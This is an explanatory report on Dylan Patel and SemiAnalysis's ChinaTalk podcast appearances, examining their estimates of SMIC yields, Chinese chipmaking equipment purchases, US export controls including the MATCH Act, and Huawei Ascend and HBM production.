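# Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis on ChinaTalk: conversations about chips, export controls and Chinese compute

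## ChinaTalk, SemiAnalysis and their joint episodes

ChinaTalk is a podcast and newsletter about China, technology and US–China relations, founded and hosted by Jordan Schneider. His short biography on the national-security site Lawfare lists earlier jobs at the Chinese video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the consultancy Eurasia Group (Schneider, 2024). ChinaTalk released 525 episodes between 2017 and May 2026, on subjects ranging from quantum computing to the US civil service. Lawfare also carries the show, but says on its *ChinaTalk* page that it has no editorial control over it. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Mallaby interviewed Schneider for the Council on Foreign Relations about US–China rivalry in AI. Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Schneider has asked Dylan Patel on and off since September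 2023 how much compute China can make or buy.

Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and the data centres that use them. He usually cites numbers, and how far to trust them depends partly on the kind of firm that produces them.

### SemiAnalysis and its business

According to *Dylan Patel*, SemiAnalysis' official biography of its founder, the firm was a "solo venture" in 2020 and has since grown into a team. Long Yue's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn retells Patel's account of growing up in his parents' motel, taking apart a broken Xbox 360 at eight, using hardware forums from the age of twelve, and working at a quantitative risk firm after university. The show notes to an interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast, credit "Doug's push to charge" as a step from free posts to a company. Doug is Doug O'Laughlin, who wrote his own chip newsletter, Fabricated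 Knowledge. By February 2025, Schneider (2025) was introducing him as part of SemiAnalysis in *SemiAnalysis + Asianometry on the AI Mandate of Heaven*.

SemiAnalysis says its newsletter, the most public part of its business, has more than 318,000 subscribers. LongPort's *Both Analyst and Investor* reports that most of them pay nothing and a minority pay $500 a year for full access. It also reports that the firm expected revenue above $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. Subscriptions bring in only a fraction of that, and the rest comes from selling research and data to start-ups, investment firms and large technology companies, including Nvidia.

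SemiAnalysis sells industry models (large datasets and forecasts covering data centres, AI chips, networking and memory), stock-market research, data feeds, and consulting for people about to invest in a chip or cloud company. Buyers of the models include the largest cloud companies, hedge funds and government agencies. SemiAnalysis' *Archive* page advertises tools including a model of spending on chipmaking machines, a map of chip factories and a calculator for the share of chips that work, all of which bear directly on what Patel says about China.

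SemiAnalysis's job advertisements give a decent idea of how it arrives at its figures. The firm wants analysts who interview executives, customers and suppliers, check important claims against independent evidence, and distinguish announced capacity from installed capacity. They must also be able to build a financial model "from incomplete data". An estimate of Chinese chip output similarly combines some observations, some supplier gossip, and assumptions that fill the gaps. SemiAnalysis probably sees more of the supply chain than almost any outsider who publishes. But readers without a subscription rarely see the spreadsheet behind an estimate, so they can't test which assumption it depends on.

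SemiAnalysis also revises its forecasting models. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) describes a revision of 13 November 2026, eleven days after the previous release, that cut forecast spending on AI chips in 2029 by 41%, to $796 billion, but barely changed the figure for 2026. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that when Patel cites figures on air, counts of what factories are making now deserve more weight than projections three years out, and every figure needs its date.

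SemiAnalysis has financial ties to investors and technology companies. Hedge funds trade on what it tells them. According to Long Yue, cloud and AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, have donated more than $50 million of hardware to its benchmark, InferenceX. AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* records a 2026 partnership with Tema ETFs, a fund company. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) reports that a private fund bearing the firm's name filed with the US securities regulator in July 2026.

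Patel answers such worries by pointing to his record with Nvidia. He told The Information that the company once briefly barred him from its events after he published material ahead of a conference. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised an InferenceX result onstage, and Patel says he published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's next chips several days later. This is some evidence of independence, although it is his own account. SemiAnalysis also has a reason to be accurate, because clients who lose money on bad numbers stop paying for them. Still, it sells to both investors in Nvidia and officials who enforce export controls, and the two groups would hope for different answers about Huawei.

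### The episodes

Patel usually appears on the show with O'Laughlin and Jon, who runs Asianometry, which the Dwarkesh Podcast calls the best YouTube channel on semiconductors and business history. The table's exact dates up to June 2025 come from ChinaTalk's episode listing, and later ones come from Transistor Radio, a podcast Patel and O'Laughlin started.

| Date | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|
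| September 2023 | Patel, O'Laughlin | Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip |
| October 2023 | Hosts of Transistor Radio | Revised US chip controls |
| 3 April 2024 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon | Intel's manufacturing and finances; Nvidia's developer conference |
| 26 November 2024 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon | The year's chip stories, including SMIC, Huawei and DeepSeek |
| 7 February 2025 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon | Cloud companies' spending; a ranking of AI companies |
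| 26 March 2025 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon | Google's AI, Intel's new chief executive, Chinese robots |
| 8 April 2025 | SemiAnalysis and Asianometry | "GreatDepressionTalk", days after new US tariffs |
| 19 April 2025 | SemiAnalysis (Patel) and Asianometry | Huawei against Nvidia; chip tariffs |
| 29 May 2025 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon | Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |
| 3 June 2025 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon | AI ranking again; US science funding and visas |
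| 26 June 2025 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon | Intel, AI salaries |
| 12 August 2025 | Panel; Patel left early | Nvidia's H20 chip, GPT-5, packaging materials |
| 1 October 2025 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon, Wei Zhou of SemiAnalysis | Intel, China, Huawei |
| 25 November 2025 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Wei Zhou | AI ranking; the AI boom compared with the railways |
| 8 January 2026 | Patel, O'Laughlin | Chipmaking equipment; the coding tool Claude Code |

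The joint episodes mix two formats, the "emergency" episode and the panel with O'Laughlin. ChinaTalk releases emergency episodes when news breaks, and the first joint episode was one. ChinaTalk's notes to it link to an article by Schneider and one by Patel, so both men had written on the subject before or around the recording. ChinaTalk applies the label loosely. Zhang and Schneider (2023), in *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, date the first conversation to the week before 18 September 2023, when Huawei's phone had been on sale for roughly two weeks. By March 2026 Schneider was wondering in ChinaTalk's notes whether a weekly emergency still deserved the name. Patel does not appear on all of the emergency episodes. In August 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China for a share of the revenue, Schneider's guests on the emergency episode were the historian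 Chris Miller and the compute researcher Lennart Heim. The panel with O'Laughlin covered the same news between discussions of GPT-5 and a packaging film.

That panel is the looser format. Schneider described the April 2024 session, recorded minutes after an earthquake in Taiwan and mostly about Intel, as "a brief hang". The June 2025 notes in *Dylan, Doug, Jon on AI Mandate of Heaven + Ezra Beef* (Schneider, 2025) list bad jokes and a book recommendation alongside the policy talk. A figure Patel gives in this setting may come from a paid model or off the top of his head, and a listener often cannot tell which.

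ChinaTalk's panel took the name Transistor Radio from a podcast that Patel and O'Laughlin already had. Their first episode covered the fourth-quarter 2021 results of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Jon joined at the tenth episode. Schneider first appeared in the October 2023 crossover, and the April 2024 episode still billed him as a guest. The two shows then became more closely linked. ChinaTalk greeted "the Transistor Radio boys" in March 2025, and by August 2025 an episode title in Lawfare's ChinaTalk listing began with the name.

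Patel missed a half-length episode in July 2025 because he was ill, which Transistor Radio numbered 37.5 and called unofficial, and he left the next one early. As of 1 June 2026, the January 2026 conversation was the latest joint episode on ChinaTalk's own feed, though Transistor Radio continued separately until at least May.

ChinaTalk's transcript of the September 2023 episode stops at a paywall, before the discussion of AI chips and what Washington should do next. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), the article behind Patel's side of that conversation, is also for paying subscribers. In the open part of the transcript, Patel acknowledges some uncertainty, calling his evidence on SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer of logic chips, "soft" and one leaked figure "hearsay".

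### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Its manufacture begins in a factory, or fab, where machines lay thin films of material on a silicon disc called a wafer. They print a circuit pattern on the films with light, etch away the unwanted parts, then clean and inspect the result. The cycle repeats many times, and O'Laughlin told Zhang and Schneider's readers to think of "thousands of steps". The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the printing step. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and its newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which draws finer lines in fewer passes. Three of the five largest equipment makers are American.

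A finished wafer holds dozens or hundreds of identical rectangular dies. The logic die does the calculating. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and 7 nm is more advanced than 14 nm. Some dies fail, and the share that works is the yield. A simple textbook model puts yield at e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, a phone chip of 1 cm² yields about 90% and an AI chip of 8 cm² about 45%. Doubling D lowers the phone chip's yield to 82% and the AI chip's to 20%. Real factories get higher yields on large chips than this model predicts, because designers can switch off a broken section and sell the rest. Still, because yield falls with size, a new process usually starts with phone chips and moves to larger chips later, as Patel explained in 2023.

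A fast logic die is of little use if it sits waiting for data. Manufacturers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that a few companies make in separate factories. At an industry panel in October 2026 the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory of the same capacity, according to Li Jia's account for Wallstreetcn. Packaging then joins logic dies and memory stacks into one component and mounts it on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board. Patel told the same panel that substrates were among the tightest constraints on the whole industry. (The Ajinomoto of the August 2025 episode is the Japanese food company whose insulating film goes into them.)

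Because every finished chip needs all of these parts, the scarcest one limits total output. For example, a hypothetical producer might have a million good logic dies and 2.4 million memory stacks, and use two dies and eight stacks per chip. It would have enough dies for 500,000 chips but enough memory for only 300,000, so better yield on the logic dies would not increase output. Much of the disagreement over Chinese production is about which input is scarcest in a given year.

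The chips are installed in servers with ordinary processors, power supplies and network links, and a data centre holds thousands of these servers. Builders measure a data centre's size by its electrical power. Li Jia puts the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre at about $40 billion in 2024 and more than $60 billion by late 2026. Patel thinks on-site turbines can ease a shortage of electricity faster than anyone can expand the supply of chips.

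### The instruments of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, can step in at several points along this chain.

Chip thresholds apply to the finished product. BIS measures a chip's performance by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold BIS set in 2022. Equipment controls apply to the machines that make the chips. Some machines need a licence for China whatever their intended use. Others need one only if they are going to a fab that makes advanced chips, so applying the rule depends on someone knowing or disclosing what the fab makes.

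The Entity List restricts sales to specific customers, including Huawei and SMIC. Schneider explained in the 2023 episode that a listed company's American suppliers need a licence for practically every transaction. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Since nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, the rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from making a chip for a Chinese customer even if neither the chip nor the payment passes through the United States.

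BIS built up the present system in three main rounds:

- On 7 October 2022 it set the first thresholds for AI chips and restricted equipment for Chinese fabs making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below. A chip had to exceed both the performance line and a limit on the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the result in China as the A800 and H800.
- On 17 October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test, which caught both of those chips, and added a measure of performance per unit of die area.
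- On 2 December 2024 it brought HBM under control, restricted more kinds of equipment, widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking machines and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

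## Chipmaking equipment and SMIC's factories

The September 2023 episode began with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose Kirin 9000S chip SMIC had made on a process it calls N+2. Patel explained that N is SMIC's 14 nm process, N+1 is about 10 nm and N+2 is about 7 nm, which is well past the limit in the 2022 export controls. SMIC had already sold an N+1 chip, but only for mining Bitcoin, which needs a narrow range of circuits. A phone chip was a much harder test because it needs a modem, processors, graphics and image processing. Some commentators countered that SMIC's yield was only 10%, which would have made the chip an expensive demonstration.

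### SMIC's yield at 7 nm

Patel had three reasons for doubting the 10% figure. The first was a leaked defect density, which an article he wrote with colleagues that month put at about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's. The second was images from TechInsights, a firm that cuts chips open and photographs them. The lines on the chip were fairly straight, and a poor process tends to leave wavy ones. The third was that speed tests posted online by owners showed similar results across phones. When Samsung struggled with a new process the year before, phones with the same Qualcomm chip had differed in speed by as much as 10%.

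The leak, if true, is the most useful of the three because it can be used directly in the yield model, Y = e^(−A × D). The die sizes here are illustrative.

| Defects per cm² (D) | Yield, 1 cm² phone chip | Yield, 6.5 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (TSMC, according to the leak) | 93% | 63% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 52% |
| 0.14 (SMIC, according to the leak) | 87% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 27% |
| 2.3 | 10% | almost zero |

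For a phone chip of this size to yield 10%, SMIC would need about sixteen times as many defects as the leak suggests. So the leak could be badly wrong and 10% would still be too low. But the model counts only chips that defects stop from working. Other chips work but run too slowly or use too much power. Engineers call this parametric yield loss, and Patel said it accounts for most losses in the industry. The leaked figure doesn't measure it.

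The images and speed tests are only weak evidence about parametric yield, because TechInsights and the phone owners saw only chips that Huawei had already accepted. Poor parametric yield makes a company's phones vary if it loosens its standards, but not if it keeps them and throws more chips away. Patel was right to call all this evidence soft. Thirteen months later, his firm reported rumours that SMIC's parametric yields were poor on advanced phone chips and especially on large ones. The 10% figure was probably too low, but the article's claim of "good yield" now looks too confident.

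SMIC could make a decent phone chip and still struggle with AI chips, because at the leaked defect density, the larger AI die's yield is less than half the phone chip's. In 2023, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be making large AI dies in about two years. Production appears to have started sooner, since by October 2024 the firm was reporting that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's Ascend 910B. However, the wafer count does not show how many working chips SMIC produced.

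In the 2023 article, Patel and colleagues also estimated how many 7 nm wafers SMIC could process. ASML said its latest DUV machine could print 330 layers an hour. They halved that to 165, assumed that each wafer needed 60 layers on such machines, and had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 of them. At that rate, 15 machines would finish about 41 wafers an hour, or 30,000 a month if they never stopped. Ignoring downtime makes the estimate too high, but counting all 60 layers makes it too low, because only about 40 are critical and older machines can print some of the rest. These errors partly cancel, so the estimate is reasonable for lithography, but it leaves out every other step in the fab and relies on hearsay for the number of machines.

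### Why SMIC had the machines

The controls had left SMIC with nearly every machine it needed. TSMC had used ASML's NXT:1980i, a DUV lithography machine, to expand its own 7 nm production past 100,000 wafers a month, and SMIC could still import that model in September 2023. Controls on equipment for other steps are even harder to enforce. O'Laughlin pointed out that a machine that deposits metal for older chips can usually deposit it for newer ones too, because lithography sets the size of the features. A fab can therefore order the machine for 28 nm production and use it for 7 nm.

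Knowing who buys a machine is of limited help because, according to Patel, some buyers pass machines on to SMIC. He said the American toolmaker Lam Research was cheerful about its Chinese sales because, although some customers had been put on the Entity List, ten new companies were building fabs. Patel accepted that some of these companies were real but said others were passing machines to SMIC. He also thought BIS gave out licences "like candy". In *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China*, Shilov writes that a US government report reached a similar conclusion about the loopholes, and he gives SMIC's 7 nm production as perhaps the best example.

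Patel also discussed whether the toolmakers knew what Chinese fabs were making with their equipment. He imagined a fab asking a service engineer for help with a 36 nm copper line. TSMC's 7 nm process has lines like that and no 14 nm process does, so the engineer should realise what the fab is making. In 2023 Patel accepted that the companies might not have known, but by December 2024 he was saying that they "definitely understand" and avoid writing it down. His accusation is informed, but he produced no documents to support it.

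In the 2023 episode, Schneider compared the supply chain to Jenga and doubted that China could replace pieces once they were removed. Patel compared it to a jigsaw puzzle, in which China can copy one missing piece from the shape of those around it, but replacing a hundred out of two hundred would take too much engineering, time and money. On this view, controls have to be broad and imposed all at once. In their 2024 report on Huawei's fabs, Patel and colleagues described how Chinese fabs put a domestic machine next to a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's readings to calibrate their own. Any Western machine that China can still buy therefore helps it replace those it can't.

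In December 2024, Welch and Schneider (2024) used Patel's jigsaw comparison again in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*. They described Washington as removing the pieces "just one at a time", which they thought was exactly what China wanted. Patel was a guest again that day, which probably explains the comparison, but by then ChinaTalk had made it part of its own written case against piecemeal controls.

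### The December 2024 controls

Schneider recorded that episode with Patel and Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS on 2 December 2024, the day BIS published its third round of rules. He gave the rules a C+. All three saw real improvements in the rules but thought they had come late, and Schneider warned that first-day opinions on 200 pages of regulation were provisional.

Patel's main evidence was the equipment makers' sales. The October 2022 rules caused a panic, but Chinese buyers then found gaps in the rules and bought heavily. China's share of sales at the major equipment makers rose from around 30% to the high 40s, peaking at 49% at some.

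Much of the detail came from a report published five weeks earlier. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that a network of fabs under Huawei's control would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up 27% on 2023 and from almost nothing in 2022. That would make Huawei the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM memory, would together rank second to TSMC. To make these estimates, SemiAnalysis traced company ownership and studied satellite photographs, one of which shows Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, building across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. The total depends heavily on which companies count as Huawei's, and the report describes its family tree as incomplete. The ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that unlisted neighbours of listed fabs were buying a great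 deal of equipment.

On ChinaTalk, Patel named three gaps that the new rules had left:

- CXMT stayed off the Entity List, although it was the largest Chinese customer of the American toolmaker Applied Materials. The 2022 rules covered DRAM at 18 nm and below. CXMT had a 17 nm process and, according to Patel, relabelled it 18.5 nm. The new rules specify physical measurements, which makes that trick harder.
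- More than half of Huawei's chip businesses were also unlisted. An official had told the Financial Times that the controls focused on advanced production, and another source said that some of the plants were not yet running.
- SMIC had two fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that carries wafers from one building to the other. One building was on the Entity List and the other could import machines for older chips. The December rules mention such links, but Patel thought SMIC's newer fabs remained largely free to buy.

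Patel responded to the official's explanation by pointing out that a fab buys its machines before it makes chips. TSMC was ordering equipment in 2025 for 2 nm chips that would go on sale in 2026, so a regulator who waited for the chips would act after the machines had arrived. Allen agreed, and said BIS was acting like a police force that needs proof of guilt when it should act like a counterintelligence service, which can withdraw a clearance on suspicion.

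They disagreed more about allies. Allen thought controls had to be multilateral or foreign suppliers would fill the gap, and he blamed the slow negotiations for much of the delay and complexity. Schneider replied that Washington did not legally need Dutch or Japanese consent, since it could apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to their companies and fine them. The December rule partly did this by covering any machine that contains a chip made with American equipment, but it exempted machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands.

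Allen also doubted that the sales boom would last. He said Chinese fabs had bought three to five years' worth of machines and were struggling to install them, so the 49% quarter included purchases meant for 2025 to 2027. He expected Chinese demand to fall within a year or two whatever Washington did. Patel thought demand would last longer, because earlier controls had led to new waves of buying and the Chinese state was paying for strategic reasons.

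So far Allen has been more accurate, at least about ASML. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, puts China at roughly 20% of ASML's expected revenue for 2026, less than half the peak Patel described. But Patel was right that the money from China would not disappear quickly. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned explainer, gives the three big American toolmakers about $19 billion of Chinese revenue in 2025, though I would not rely heavily on an anonymous figure.

 

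A falling share also has other possible causes. ASML's sales to the rest of the world have grown with the AI boom, and Chinese fabs have more domestic machines to choose from.

### Equipment before chips

If Washington can impose only limited restrictions, Patel would start with chipmaking equipment, because a machine keeps producing chips for years while each chip does a limited amount of work before it is obsolete. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimates that a $2 billion fab for older chips will produce more than $15 billion worth of them over its life. It therefore recommends tighter rules on equipment than on chips, and still tighter rules on the equipment's critical components.

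Patel's firm returned to the point in April 2025, when Huawei launched a large AI system. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* traced the system's chips to tens of billions of dollars' worth of American, Dutch and Japanese machines, foreign memory and TSMC wafers, and urged Washington to focus on these supplies. Patel and O'Laughlin discussed the system and the American response that month in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. In August, the notes to *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart* (Schneider, 2025) raised the possibility that selling memory and equipment was "an even bigger deal" than selling Nvidia chips. Patel was not on that episode, so the agreement is not evidence of his influence.

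By November 2026, Patel was backing equipment controls like those in the MATCH Act. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues (2026) preferred that approach and opposed RASA, a bill aimed at Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. They argued that remote use earns American companies money and that Washington can monitor it and cut it off, which nobody can do with an etching machine in Shenzhen. Alongside equipment controls, they favoured Biden-style "diffusion" rules on chips. The weakness of putting equipment first is that a ban on new machines does little about the chips China can already make or buy. Someone who expects the next two years of AI to be decisive may reasonably care more about those chips.

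The MATCH Act is short for the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. The committee text from April 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would work roughly as follows:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify "chokepoint" equipment, which China and the other countries of concern cannot make in volume at a comparable standard. They also identify the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips.
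2. Exports of chokepoint equipment to anywhere in China face a presumption of denial, except to existing fabs that foreign companies own and run.
3. Servicing machines at the identified Chinese fabs requires a licence. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.
4. Allies have 240 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they do not, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to their companies' machines, even where the American content is tiny.

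The countrywide rule would make the wafer bridge much less useful, because an unlisted building next door could no longer import chokepoint machines freely. The threshold for American content would fall to zero, an option *Fab Whack-A-Mole* had discussed when the usual figure was 25%. Patel and colleagues thought a zero threshold for both sales and servicing could badly handicap existing Chinese fabs or shut them down within six months. They also expected it to anger allies, provoke a severe Chinese response and encourage foreign companies to redesign their machines without American parts.

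### The toolmakers' objections

Toolmakers have long argued that export controls make them lose sales to foreign rivals. Two Californian members of Congress warned the Commerce Department in 2024 that some companies risked a "death spiral". *Fab Whack-A-Mole* points instead to two years of near-record revenue and rising margins, but says the main reason was Chinese customers exploiting gaps in the controls. Those results therefore don't show how much the companies would lose if the gaps were closed. Lam Research is a better test because the 2022 rules did cut it off from perhaps its largest customer, a Chinese maker of flash memory. It recovered within a year by selling to others.

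SemiAnalysis accepts part of the objection. Only Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron can make a certain cold-etching machine for advanced flash memory, so banning Lam alone would give the Chinese market to Tokyo Electron. The toolmakers therefore want looser rules, whereas SemiAnalysis wants the same rules for everyone.

ASML, which would lose the most from the same rules for everyone, argues that a ban would speed up China's own equipment industry, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026). Patel and colleagues think Beijing will replace foreign machines anyway and that continued sales help it do so. Chinese toolmakers are advancing. An article in the policy journal American Affairs projects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could fill half its floor with domestic machines, and in July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported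 progress in lithography, the hardest category. Both sides can cite that progress as evidence, because it came under partial controls, with Western machines still arriving. It also limits how long Patel's strategy can work, since a machine stops being a chokepoint once China can make a good enough version itself.

The bill is still before Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), and a Senate version has sponsors from both parties. In July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), lawmakers moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that this had made adoption much more likely and that the priority was now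 to get the act out of the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that the bill gives allies 150 days to comply, as the original version did, so the deadline may still be changing.

On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, warned of disruption to chip supply chains. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

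## How many AI chips Huawei can make

In April 2025 Huawei launched the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips by optical fibre. A 910C has about a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's competing Blackwell chip. On ChinaTalk that month, Patel argued that systems matter more than individual chips, and that Huawei had built a better system than Nvidia out of worse parts.

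### The CloudMatrix 384

Nvidia's competing product, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 chips inside one rack with copper cable. Copper works at these speeds only over very short distances, so Huawei used optical links to spread its system across 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 32 chips each, and four hold the switches that connect the chips. Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's, each with a third of the performance, so its total performance is about 1.8 times as high. SemiAnalysis put the system at 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), with 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's rack.

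The main running cost is electricity. Patel said that Huawei's system draws 550 kW, compared with 140 kW for Nvidia's, or 3.9 times as much. He summarized the tradeoff as "2-3x the power to achieve 2-3x the performance". His firm's written report gives the figures as 4.1 times the power for less than twice the compute, or about 2.5 times as much power per operation. The spoken summary makes the two systems sound about equally efficient, so the written figures are the better ones to use.

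Patel thinks China can supply the power because it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. That seems right, but a CloudMatrix also uses 768 logic dies and 3,072 HBM stacks, over five times as many of each as the Nvidia rack. So linking more chips together helps only if Huawei can make enough of them.

In the same episode, Patel proposed high tariffs on finished electronics, low or delayed tariffs on parts that American factories import, and tariff refunds on parts later exported inside other goods.

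### Dies and memory

Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and whichever runs out first limits Huawei's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimated the supply of both.

| Input | Amount | 910Cs it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2.9 million | 1.45 million |
| Foreign HBM stacks | 13 million | 1.6 million |
| CXMT's HBM stacks, forecast for 2026 | 2 million | 250,000 |

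Huawei obtained the TSMC dies despite US controls by buying about $500 million worth of wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis expected this stockpile to run out by mid-2026 and SMIC to take over as supplier. It forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

In April, Patel said that SMIC could supply millions of Ascends even at a "paltry 20%" yield. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so a 20% yield gives 16 good ones. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would make 3.8 million good dies a year, enough for 1.9 million 910Cs. The claim is plausible if SMIC gives Huawei nearly half of its advanced capacity and packaging losses are small.

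Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The research group Epoch AI later put the 2025 total at about 800,000. The US Commerce Department had said Huawei could make only 200,000 that year, about a quarter of those estimates. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that implies about 300,000 910Cs for 2025.

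SemiAnalysis' figures also leave some memory unexplained. If a 910B uses four stacks, half as many as a 910C, production in 2024 and 2025 would have used eight or nine million of the 13 million stacks. Yet Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Other Chinese chip designers and packaging losses could account for the remaining four million or so. But those stacks would be enough for about 500,000 more 910Cs, so the forecast for 2026 depended heavily on whether they had been used.

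### HBM on ChinaTalk

In ChinaTalk's December 2024 episode on the new controls, Patel said that HBM makes up roughly half of an AI chip's manufacturing cost and that Chinese HBM production lagged behind SMIC's progress in logic. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Nvidia, so China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales. Most of that memory ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips.

BIS allowed a month before full compliance with its HBM rule. Schneider predicted "planes loaded with high-bandwidth memory" over the holidays. Patel was more understanding, because Samsung had stocks of an older type, HBM2E, that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted. The following September, his firm estimated that Samsung had shipped 7 million stacks to China during the month BIS allowed. That is enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascends in the firm's 2025 estimate. Washington had signalled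 the ban for months, so some of those stacks might have gone to China earlier if BIS had set a shorter deadline. Still, Schneider's prediction was right, and by April Patel was criticising the long warning too.

SemiAnalysis also described a way round the ban. The rule covered loose HBM stacks but still allowed exports of chips that contained HBM, provided the chips were slow enough. According to SemiAnalysis:

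1. CoAsia, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, sold stacks to Faraday, a chip design company.
2. Faraday had a packaging firm mount them beside a cheap 16 nm logic die.
3. Faraday shipped the package to China legally.
4. The Chinese buyer melted the solder and removed the memory.

SemiAnalysis suspected that the companies used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy. Its public evidence included a jump in CoAsia's revenue in 2025, which fits the account but doesn't prove it. ChinaTalk's April transcript prints three paragraphs of the SemiAnalysis report on this route directly after Patel mentions it, which is clear evidence of the report's influence. In September, Patel and colleagues said they believed the trade had stopped because they exposed it, and pointed to CoAsia's revenue returning to normal.

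That April, ChinaTalk also published an article on Chinese memory, Ray Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances*. It put CXMT three to four years behind the leaders in HBM and reported that the company was aiming for HBM3 in 2026 and the next version, HBM3E, in 2027. Wang later wrote for SemiAnalysis and was first author of its June 2026 study of CXMT, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel), but this is not evidence that SemiAnalysis influenced the ChinaTalk article. In November 2025, ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* returned to Wang's article and argued that a shortage of advanced equipment would keep holding China back.

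### The forecast for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. Once its foreign memory stacks were gone, and assuming no smuggling, Huawei would depend on about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had memory for every available die, but that would take over 40 million stacks.

Nobody outside Huawei has published a reliable count for 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. Epoch built up the total from the memory available for each chip:

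| Chip | Likely source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

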